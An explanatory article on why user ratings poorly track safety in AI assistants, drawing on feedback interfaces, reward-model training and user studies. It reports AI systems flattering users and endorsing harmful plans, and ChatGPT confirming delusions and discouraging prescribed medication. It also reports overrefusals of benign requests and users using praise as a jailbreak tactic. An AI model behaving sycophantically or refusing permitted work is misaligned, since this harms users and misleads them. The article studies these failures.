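# Separating user dissatisfaction from safety signals in AI feedback

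## What user feedback records and what it is used for

User feedback on AI systems is the information people give, deliberately or in passing, about answers from assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Developers use it to look for faults in released models and to train later ones. Most of it records whether the user liked an answer. Developers also need to know whether the answer did harm, and whether the user liked it is a poor guide to that.

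If a developer counts only thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, a safety warning can be recorded as a failure and dangerous advice as a success. In one hypothetical but ordinary case, a man on the blood thinner warfarin asks an assistant whether he can take ibuprofen for his back. The assistant tells him that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding and that he should ask a pharmacist for something else. He already has ibuprofen at home and doesn't want to go out, so he clicks thumbs-down. In another, a woman tells the same assistant that her beta blocker, a heart medicine, makes her tired. It replies that she knows her own body best and can stop today, and she clicks thumbs-up. Stopping a beta blocker abruptly can bring on chest pain and, in some patients, a heart attack.

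An *approval signal* is any sign of whether a user liked a response: a thumbs-up, a heart, a complaint about tone, a thank-you. A *safety signal* is evidence that a response caused or could cause harm, or broke the developer's written safety rules, whether or not the user liked it. Together, the two signals sort responses into four groups, based on whether the user liked the response and whether there is evidence of a safety problem.

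| | Safe | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Liked** | Welcome safe answer | Pleasing harmful answer (the beta blocker advice) |
| **Disliked** | Unwelcome correct answer (the warfarin warning), or a poor answer that hurts nobody | Unwelcome harmful answer |

Anyone who treats user ratings as judgments of safety will mistake correct answers that users dislike for faults, and harmful answers that users like for good work. The second mistake is harder to catch, because a thumbs-up on dangerous advice gives nobody a reason to review it. A thumbs-down on a sound warning at least brings the conversation to someone's attention, and a reviewer can see that the warning was right.

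Users also dislike safe answers for good reasons, such as padding or a wrong release date for a film. The developer should fix these flaws, but they are not evidence of harm. One report can contain both an approval signal and a safety signal, as in "Your bot was rude and it told my father to double his dose." Sorting each message into a single category would lose one of those signals.

Safety signals can come from automated tools, without a user complaint. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, runs detection models that flag potentially harmful content under its usage policy, and warns that they produce false positives and false negatives. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated tools that check prompts, responses and uploads in ChatGPT.

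### The channels

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) examined ChatGPT's interface as of May 2023. Each answer had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. Clicking either one opened a text box, with checkboxes based on the idea that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. Users who asked for a second version of an answer could also mark it as better, worse or the same. Drawing on a survey of 526 people, Cooper and Zafiroglu concluded that these features encourage simple, frequent feedback about performance from one user at a time. OpenAI had asked for broader feedback at launch. Its announcement invited reports of harmful outputs, and until the end of 2022 the company ran a competition for free-form reports on risks, with a separate web form for entries and $500 in credits for winners.

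The reasons a user can select after giving a thumbs-down affect what a developer can learn from it. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, a guide for interface designers, allows either checkboxes, which let the user select several reasons, or radio buttons, which let the user select only one. With radio buttons, a user whose chatbot was rude and also doubled a medication dose can report only one of those problems.

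Report forms and support messages take more effort than thumbs ratings, but they can also collect feedback from people who cannot give a rating. According to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, anyone who opens a shared ChatGPT conversation can report it without signing in. This matters for third parties because someone harmed by another person's conversation has no answer of their own to rate.

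Conversations contain far more feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 public conversations. They had one category for praise and four for dissatisfaction: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information. In longer conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. This feedback was hard to detect automatically. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, found only about 36 percent of the feedback messages when it had to label whole conversations, though a newer model may well do better. Even a perfect labeller would mark the correct warning in the warfarin example as unsatisfactory if the man asked again whether *one* ibuprofen would be all right, because he would be rephrasing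 his request.

Then there is behaviour: copying an answer, skipping it, leaving. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write the difficulty with such traces as a product,

$$Y = Y^* \cdot T,$$

where $Y^*$ is 1 if the user really liked the response, $T$ is 1 if the user is disposed to act on that, and $Y$ is the copy or click that the log shows. A copy means that both were 1. No copy could mean dislike, or it could mean a contented reader who had no use for the text. People copy good factual answers into their notes but rarely copy a friendly chat, however much they enjoyed it, so silence means different things in different settings. Wang and colleagues estimate $Y^*$ and $T$ separately in order to correct for this.

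If the correction works, they recover what users like. In one of their three test datasets, they use harm-severity labels in place of user preferences, which assumes that users like exactly what is safe. That assumption is convenient for testing the statistics, but it doesn't hold for the woman with the beta blocker.

### The menus in 2026

Users of the major assistants mostly report harm through the same feedback channel as other complaints. The separate forms are mainly for reporting violations of the law or the company's terms, and they exist partly because companies have a legal duty to offer a way to report.

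According to OpenAI's help page on reporting content, ChatGPT users can report a safety concern by tapping thumbs-down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". Users reach this option through the button for disliking an answer, so a user who was pleased with dangerous advice has no reason to open it. OpenAI also has a separate web form for reporting conversations, shared links and other material that may violate its terms or the law.

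Gemini works much the same way. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, users click "Good response" or "Bad response" and may then pick a reason, one of which is "Offensive / Unsafe". That label covers both a tasteless joke and an answer that recommends a lethal dose. "Report legal issue" is in a different menu. Users report a dangerous but lawful answer through "Bad response" or the general form for reporting a problem.

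Anthropic offers more ways to report problems with Claude. In *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, the company asks people to email safety issues with enough detail to reproduce them. It provides one form for content that breaks its usage policies or local law, another for jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safety measures) that work across many harmful requests, and a report button on shared chats. But the email address for safety issues also takes complaints that the safety measures get in users' way, so reports of harmful answers and of overrefusals (refusals of requests that were safe to answer) can arrive in the same inbox. The usage policy separates reports even less. In the clause that ConductAtlas' *Anthropic · Anthropic Usage Policy* reproduces, Anthropic directs reports of inaccurate, biased and harmful outputs to the same email address or the thumbs-down button.

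In its transparency note for consumer Copilot, Microsoft (2026) asks people who encounter "harmful or unexpected content" to report it through the ordinary feedback tool. Its operations teams review this feedback. The note broadly defines good performance as the application doing what users expect. By that definition, the warfarin warning is a performance failure, though Microsoft also separately tests for harmful content whenever the product changes.

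Products also differ in what they send with a rating. Microsoft's help page for Copilot in its office applications states that clicking a thumb sends only the rating. If the user then presses "Submit", the prompt and response are sent too, but the chat history is sent only with permission. The consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's identity before staff use the feedback, and does not combine the feedback with that user's other conversations. This is good privacy practice, but it makes safety work harder. If the woman comes back a week later and describes chest pain, the record of her thumbs-up will not show it.

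### Monitoring

The simplest use of feedback is to count it and look for changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this before a full launch. It gives a candidate model to a small number of users in an A/B test, in which different groups get different versions, and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns.

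Complaints after launch can reveal faults that the developer's tests missed. In early March 2026, Anthropic began looking into reports that its programming tool Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three separate changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle, and a new instruction to be brief had hurt code quality. Each change affected different users on a different schedule. At first the engineers could hardly tell the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither internal use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems. The engineers had fixed all three by April 20 and credited users who had sent reports through the tool's feedback command or posted reproducible examples online.

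These quality faults annoyed users, and complaints are a good way to catch faults of that kind. Nothing in the episode suggests that complaints would also have revealed a harm that users were happy with.

Feedback also affects which conversations engineers can read. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's explanation that, during an earlier run of bugs, its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not reported as feedback. So the conversations that developers can examine most closely tend to be the ones that users chose to rate.

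### From ratings to a retrained model

To retrain a model, a company starts with one that has learned from large amounts of text, trains it further on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's description, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

People cannot rate every response that this process needs, so developers train a *reward model* to score responses and then use its scores to train another model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta did this with the heart that users of its chatbot can put on a message. Users gave one to about 0.1 percent of messages. The team assembled a million examples and over-represented messages with hearts so that they made up a tenth. Each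 example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a label $h$, which was 1 for a heart and 0 for none.

They then took a small language model and replaced its final layer, so that in place of text it produced one number $p$, the estimated probability of a heart. Training lowers the penalty

$$-\left[h \log p + (1-h)\log(1-p)\right].$$

For a message that got a heart, an estimate of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and an estimate of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3. Over a million examples, the model learns which features go with hearts. When the data are choices between two answers, developers instead train the reward model so that the difference between its two scores predicts which answer the person picked.

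In the last stage a larger model writes several responses to each prompt, four in Meta's case. The reward model scores them, and training shifts the larger model towards the best one. Wang and colleagues give the general form of the goal, which is to maximise the expected score, usually minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

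Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started as, KL measures how much the two differ in what they would write, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty keeps the model's outputs close to those of the starting model, but it does not test whether the score rewards the right thing.

The label $h$ depends only on whether somebody tapped a heart, so training on it preserves which row of the table a response falls in but not which column. As a result, Han and colleagues' reward model sometimes marked down valid refusals, and they relied on a separate safety reward model, trained on experts' labels, to counteract this. They also used the heart model for monitoring. Its average scores on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with actual changes in the rate of hearts across ten versions of the chatbot, so it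 could predict before release whether users would like a new version. They recommended using it this way only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

Whether a thumbs-up or thumbs-down click is used in training depends on the company's terms. By default, Anthropic does not train on its business customers' conversations. The commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that the company may do so once a user submits thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. OpenAI added thumbs data as an extra reward signal in an April 2025 update to its model GPT-4o. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become markedly more sycophantic, or inclined to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

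*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind the code editor Cursor retrains its programming model on users' reactions. The company tracks, among other measures, whether the model's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Collecting the reactions, turning them into rewards, updating the model and testing it takes about five hours, so the company can release several new versions in a day.

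## What users complain about

Most users who complain to an assistant mid-conversation are objecting to an ordinary failing, such as a misread request or a missing detail. Few of these complaints are about refusals, because assistants seldom refuse. But when an assistant does refuse, or admits that it has no answer, users rate it harshly, even when that was the safe or honest response.

### Complaints inside conversations

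Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand from two public collections. About two thirds came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where people mostly try models out to compare them. The rest came from WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their chat logs and used it for everyday tasks. Even careful readers sometimes disagree about whether a user is complaining. Two of the researchers separately labelled about half of the conversations, and their agreement was 0.70 on whether a message contained any feedback and 0.60 on the exact kind of feedback, on a scale (Cohen's kappa) where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

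A larger analysis used GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback. The model missed most of it, and about 39 percent of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

Liu and colleagues then looked for causes of complaint other than bad answers. Refusals explained very little. They made up about 2.5 percent of responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M and less than 1 percent in WildChat, and their share was much the same whether users had complained, praised or done neither. Badly written requests explained slightly more. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, requests that led to complaints scored slightly lower for quality than random ones, but WildChat showed no such pattern. Liu and colleagues conclude that most negative feedback came from inadequate answers.

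That is a good reason for developers to take complaints seriously. A user who asks for a label on the y-axis of a plot has noticed a real omission, even though it isn't a safety problem. Most of the answers in these logs came from 2023 models, so the mix of faults will have changed since.

The praise was more worrying. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Liu and colleagues read the conversations and found users praising models for answering improper requests. Some users in LMSYS-Chat-1M also used praise as a jailbreak tactic, to coax the model into harmful tasks.

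Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints make good training material. A complaint often contains what the user wanted instead, and they tried to use that content. They collected 20,000 exchanges in which the detector had found a complaint, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a new answer to each original request. In one version it saw only the request. In the other it also saw the first answer and the complaint. For comparison, it wrote new answers to 20,000 random requests. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers, and scored them on two benchmarks. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-part questions that people wrote for the purpose. WildBench uses longer and more complicated requests from real users. Training on WildChat conversations gave these scores (higher is better):

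| Training material | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers to those requests, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

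Of the three kinds of training, using the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench but the worst on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. Training on LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations gave similar results, except that the complaints did not help Mistral on MT-Bench.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. Complaints may help only with easier tasks, or the requests in WildBench may already be clear and complete, so that a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows them less closely. One of their side experiments, on LMSYS-Chat-1M, fits the second explanation. A reward model compared answers written with the complaint in view against answers written without it. When the reward model saw only the original request, the answers that used the complaint won 19 percent of the time. When it also saw the complaint, they won 48 percent. These answers seem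 to have suited the user's second message better than the first, which they were supposed to answer. The detector's false alarms probably also hurt the results, since some of the "complaints" in the training data weren't complaints.

A cruder method trains the model towards praised answers and away from criticised ones, without using the content of the complaints. It left Vicuna's MT-Bench score about the same and lowered its WildBench score.

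### Admitting ignorance

When an assistant doesn't know the answer, users tend to be happier if it guesses than if it admits it doesn't know. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* with 599 people in the United States. Each participant rated 18 responses to general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the responses in advance, with a correct answer, a hallucination (a plausible but false answer) and a refusal for each question.

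The researchers split the participants into five groups. One group saw nine correct answers, nine hallucinations and no refusals. Two groups saw two refusals each and two saw four, with the remaining responses divided equally between correct answers and hallucinations. At each refusal level, one group got bare refusals such as "I'm unable to answer that question," and the other was also given a reason, either that the system had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. The refusals were admissions of ignorance and never mentioned safety, so the experiment tests how people respond to honesty, and separate evidence is needed for safety refusals.

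All four groups that saw refusals were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with hallucinations and least satisfied with refusals. On a scale from 1 to 5, correct answers scored about 0.75 points higher than hallucinations, and definite answers, true and false combined, scored about 1.9 points higher than refusals. Bare refusals averaged 1.2.

Participants rated the hallucinations 0.82 points less accurate than the correct answers, but they didn't firmly believe the hallucinations were false. The average accuracy rating was 3.5, which puts the hallucinations at about 3.1, near the middle of the scale. People were apparently happier with an answer they half trusted than with no answer. This is a problem for a developer who wants satisfaction ratings to reward honesty, because a model trained on them would learn to guess.

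Giving a reason for refusals raised satisfaction with them when they were rare, from 1.23 to 1.91 in the groups that saw two. In the groups that saw four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance. Participants also rated the system's other answers no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

Yet when Nahar and colleagues asked participants at the end to rate the whole system, including its trustworthiness and usefulness, the five groups gave about the same ratings. A user who dislikes a refusal may not think less of the product. The exception was people who, according to a questionnaire, strongly prefer definite answers to uncertainty. They rated the system that never refused more highly and were worse at telling correct answers from hallucinations.

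The setting was artificial in an important way because participants had no stake in the answers. Someone who had acted on a false answer about a drug might well rate it differently.

### Safety refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues studied refusals on safety grounds. Their 480 participants put prepared questions to chatbots and rated 3,840 responses in total. Each question sounded harmless but came with a motive for the participant to adopt. For example, a participant asking how to prevent network intrusions might play an IT specialist protecting an employer or a hacker looking for ways around the defences.

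The chatbot gave either a full answer or one of four weaker responses. It could refuse without elaboration (bare refusal), refuse and give the reason (explained refusal), offer something related (redirection), or give general information without the usable details and not mention that it had left them out (partial compliance). The table shows how each weaker response changed the ratings, on seven-point scales, compared with a full answer.

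| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Perceived transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | +1.11 | −0.94 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | +2.31 | −1.10 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | +2.27 | −1.77 |
| Bare refusal | −3.45 | +2.85 | −2.63 |

Full answers averaged 5.52 for satisfaction, so a bare refusal brought the rating down to about 2. Wording clearly matters. Partial compliance lowered the rating by less than half as much as a bare refusal, which is why Zheng and colleagues recommend it. However, the last column shows that participants rated partial compliance at least as transparent as an explained refusal, although the chatbot said it was holding something back only in the explained refusal. Even the question about transparency seems to have measured how much participants liked the response.

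Participants also rated bare refusals 2.36 points less ethically appropriate than full answers, and the motive they had been playing made almost no difference to that rating. Motive did affect their satisfaction when the AI held something back. Partial compliance lowered satisfaction by about 0.8 points among participants playing a harmless motive and about 2 points among those playing a harmful one. If real users behave the same way, some of the angriest feedback on refusals will come from the people the developer had most reason to refuse.

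These figures do not separate justified refusals, which the developer's written rules call for, from unjustified ones. The questions included how vaccines work and what the benefits of a balanced diet are. A chatbot that won't answer those is overrefusing by any sensible rule, whatever the user's intent, and users are right to complain.

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied people's own requests on Chatbot Arena, where users put a question to two anonymous models and then pick the better answer or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier that was 88 percent accurate on responses it had not seen. The classifier then sorted the responses in 49,938 single-question comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36 percent of their comparisons. Refusals that cited a technical limit, such as having no access to live data, won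 16 percent, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8 percent. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4 percent of the time.

Some of that gap could arise because weaker models refuse more often, or because refusals are short. But with statistical controls for the models and for the length and relevance of the responses, an ethical refusal ("I won't") still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for a technical refusal ("I can't").

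Wording also mattered here. Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had win rates 9 points higher, and staying closer to the subject of the request added 1.6 points. Responses that voiced an ethical concern but then attempted the task did far better, winning 27 percent of the time against ordinary answers.

Users were probably right to vote against many of these refusals. OpenAI's automated moderation tool did not flag 70 percent of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds. These unflagged requests included light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games. The tool can miss subtle dangers, so the true share of overrefusals may be lower. Refusals won 11 percent of comparisons when the tool had flagged the request and 7 percent when it had not. They won 15 to 17 percent when the request involved hate speech or illegal activity, and about half of the comparisons involving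 illegal activity ended in a tie. A single vote therefore does little to help a developer distinguish a needless refusal of a joke from a proper refusal to help with a crime, because neither wins often.

Chatbot Arena also puts the alternative right next to the refusal, which ordinary products don't do. A disappointed user there may simply leave. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how often this happens, using logs of 15 models from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. A plain comparison would mislead, because people who send risky requests are more likely to leave whatever the model does. Kireyev got around this by exploiting the randomness in how models write. The same model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer a nearly identical one, so chance does part of the work of an experiment. The quantity of interest is

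$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[C_1 - C_0 \mid \text{refused}],$$

where $C_1$ is 1 if the user would send another message after a refusal, and $C_0$ is 1 if the user would do so after an answer. The average covers only conversations in which the model did refuse. For one model, Koala-13B, refusals appeared to cost 21 percentage points before this correction and 3 after it.

In seven of the thirteen combinations of model and dataset with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and was about 10 points for the January 2024 version. For a version from between those dates, short refusals reduced the likelihood of continuing by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6, consistent with Pasch's finding about length.

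In one of the six sets of conversations, which used GPT-3.5, users if anything stayed longer after a refusal. Kireyev found that 78 percent of their next non-blank messages repeated the refused request or pushed it further. A developer who counts continued conversation as a sign of satisfaction would record these users as satisfied. It would be more accurate to treat their rephrasing as a complaint and record them as dissatisfied.

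### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Some people complain outside the product. In the United States, many of these complaints reach the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, which stores them in a database for law enforcement. The agency uses them to direct investigations and spot trends in fraud, but doesn't respond to each one.

FedScoop and Gizmodo each obtained complaints about AI through public records requests. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints involving several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* describes 93 complaints about ChatGPT, filed over roughly a year. The two sets may overlap, and neither outlet could verify the complaints.

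Many complaints concern money and service. In the text the FTC released to FedScoop, people describe duplicate charges, subscriptions they couldn't cancel, usage limits they hadn't been told about, and lost files. One person lost thousands to fraudsters who advertised a fake job reviewing hotels, on a website with "openai" in its address. That is a serious harm, but no change to ChatGPT's answers would have prevented it.

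Other complaints allege that bad output caused damage. Gizmodo mentions a dog that fell ill after ChatGPT gave faulty instructions for feeding a puppy, and a person who burned their skin following its advice on cleaning a washing machine. A user in Taiwan told the FTC that commands from ChatGPT had wiped several storage drives, erasing evidence for a lawsuit. If these accounts are accurate, the users were unhappy because the answers were harmful, so each complaint is both an approval signal and a safety signal. In these cases, a developer would find the danger just by following up on dissatisfaction.

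A few complaints describe severe psychological harm. A person in their sixties in Virginia reported staying awake for more than 24 hours in fear of assassination. They said ChatGPT had told them a story of murder plots and surveillance over several weeks and, when asked, confirmed that it was real. A mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She could not find a phone number for OpenAI.

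Some of these people complained only once they could no longer believe what the chatbot had told them. A user in Washington state described 71 exchanges over 57 minutes in which ChatGPT kept confirming that the user was not hallucinating. ChatGPT then took this back, and the user complained as much about the reversal as about the reassurance. A user in Florida had come to see ChatGPT as a spiritual mentor, and complained after realising that the relationship was synthetic. Either user might have given the conversation an excellent rating an hour or a week earlier.

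The evidence in the complaints is often poor. Several people quote the chatbot's statements that it manipulates users, ignores their privacy settings or was built to deceive. A sycophantic model may say almost anything about itself if the user presses it, so these statements prove little about what the company did. The conversation may still be worth examining, because telling a distressed person such things is itself a bad response.

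A complaint that looks like a matter of taste can also report something more serious. In one excerpt that FedScoop printed, a user complains about OpenAI's sudden removal of GPT-4o, a model that many users were fond of. The user reports shaking uncontrollably, being unable to eat, and having a psychiatrist who had to adjust their medication. A reviewer who filed this under "prefers the old model" would be correct but would miss the reported health problems, which matter more.

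Counting complaints is a poor way to decide which of them to act on. A developer who ranked problems by volume would attend to a hundred double charges before one message like the mother's. But a double charge is a small loss that a refund can fix, while a person in a delusional state who stops taking medication may suffer lasting harm. The same fault could also affect other conversations that no parent sees. The developer can't tell from her message alone how common the fault is, or even whether events happened as she described them. Still, unlike the billing complaints, however justified those are, her message gives the developer enough reason to find the conversation and read it.

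## Harm that users approve of or cannot see

Users often have no complaint about a harmful answer. In one case, a mother in Utah, rather than her son, reported what ChatGPT was telling him. Users may like the answer or be unable to see what is wrong with it, or the harm may come later or fall on someone else. Several of these reasons can apply at once. The woman who stopped taking her beta blocker liked the advice and had not yet come to any harm when she clicked thumbs-up.

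### Advice that takes the user's side

People like hearing that they are right, even when they are wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. When asked for everyday advice, the models did this 48 percent more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time. In other prompts, users described potentially harmful plans, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. Of the responses that took a clear position, 47 percent endorsed the plan.

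Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested how such answers affect their readers. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the same forum, again one where the forum had blamed the author. They then read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that was either sycophantic or critical. The table shows how much higher or lower participants scored on seven-point scales after sycophantic replies than after critical ones.

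| | Imagined dilemma, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dilemma, stated source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

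In every experiment, participants preferred the sycophantic replies, which made them less willing to repair the relationship by apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour. After sycophantic replies, they were also less likely to apologise or admit fault in letters to the other person (50 percent, compared with 75 percent after critical replies). A developer who chose between the two models by user ratings would choose the sycophantic one.

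A warm, chatty tone made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Participants who believed that an AI had written the reply rated it lower than those who believed that a person had, but the reply influenced both groups about equally. So a user can somewhat distrust an adviser and still be influenced by its advice.

The experiments had no neutral replies for comparison, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. This leaves open whether participants enjoyed the flattery or just disliked the criticism. The distinction hardly matters to a developer who ranks answers by rating, since the sycophantic answer ranks higher either way. A more serious limitation is that nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of those participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined dilemmas avoid this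 problem, and the effects on judgment were larger there, but those participants had nothing at stake.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that sycophancy was widespread among AI assistants and "likely driven in part by human preference judgments favoring sycophantic responses" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Cheng and colleagues later added evidence of how the preferred answers affect people's judgment.

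### How Claude users rated risky conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues reported in *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026) on how real users rate conversations that could harm them. They studied "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not truly their own, or act against their values.

The study separates three kinds of distortion potential. *Reality distortion potential* arises when Claude might give the user a false picture of the world, for example by agreeing that relatives are conspiring against them. *Value judgment distortion potential* arises when the user lets Claude make moral judgments for them, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the answer. *Action distortion potential* arises when the user lets Claude make their personal decisions or choose their words, for example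 by sending an ex-partner messages that Claude wrote in full.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where these risks hardly arise, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each kind of risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. In tests, more than 95 percent of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

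The researchers applied this to 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In effect this was an *audit sample*, a set of conversations chosen for safety review regardless of whether the user complained. Severe cases were rare, which Anthropic puts at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those on software development.

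To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers turned to a separate collection of more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each kind of potential, they took the conversations graded moderate or severe and calculated

$$\text{positivity rate} = \frac{\text{thumbs up}}{\text{thumbs up} + \text{thumbs down}}.$$

All three kinds had a higher rate than the baseline, which is the rate across all rated conversations. The pattern held across subjects, so the reason isn't simply that people rate personal conversations more generously than coding help.

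The researchers also looked for signs that the risk had become real. The positivity rate was still above the baseline where users had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, but it was well below the baseline where they had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgments. Users in the latter group often voiced regret. Some had sent Claude-drafted messages to relatives or people they were dating, and later wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their intuition.

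Some users surely change their minds once they see the consequences, but the low ratings also partly reflect how the study identified these cases. It counted regret as one sign that a user had acted against their own values, so this group was bound to include unhappy people. The high ratings for false beliefs have a similar weakness. Signs of a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and someone who writes that is likely to click thumbs-up. Even so, a developer who searched only the thumbs-down conversations would find many of the users with regrets and miss most of those who were still deceived.

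The ratings have other limits. Each one applied to a whole conversation, so there is no way to tell which answer pleased the user. Without comparison answers, it is also unclear how the same person would have rated a reply that challenged them. Cheng and colleagues' experiments provide that comparison, but only for personal conflicts. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

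The researchers could also see only one conversation at a time, so they missed any regret that users voiced later or elsewhere. They therefore think the rates they found in the December sample are probably lower bounds. Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs of actual action distortion appeared in 0.018 percent.

Among the rated conversations, the share with at least moderate potential rose during the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why it rose. One possible explanation they suggest is that as models improve, users have fewer plain failures to report, so risky personal conversations make up a larger share of what they rate.

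### Testing a reward model on the same problem

Developers don't usually train on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model, which they call a preference model. Its training was meant to make it favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They checked whether it would favour disempowering answers, as users seemed to.

Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that each ended with a user inviting a disempowering answer, such as by asking Claude to confirm a belief or make a decision. The researchers kept the 360 that most often drew disempowering answers in a trial run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and Opus 4.5 marked the ones that supported the distortion.

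The researchers next used the reward model to choose among the answers, a method known as best-of-$N$ sampling. From $N$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to a request $x$, it picks

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i} r(x, y_i),$$

the answer with the highest score $r$. A larger $N$ gives the reward model more choice and therefore more influence over the result. If it favoured disempowering answers, their share among the winners would rise as $N$ grew, and if it disfavoured them the share would fall. In fact the share changed little in either direction.

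This is better than the thumbs ratings would suggest, but it also means the reward model did little to remove the problem. The conversations were artificial and chosen to be difficult, so the result doesn't measure how often the model goes wrong in ordinary use. The experiment also didn't train a new model, although researchers have done so elsewhere using simulated user approval.

Some of the answers marked as disempowering also look harmless. In one example, a tired user who hasn't eaten and has a report due asks the assistant to "just decide for me". The answer marked as disempowering tells the user to eat something, take ten minutes away from the computer and then work for 45 minutes. Another answer gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The reward model scored the first answer 0.84 and the second −0.14. Many people would reasonably prefer the first answer too.

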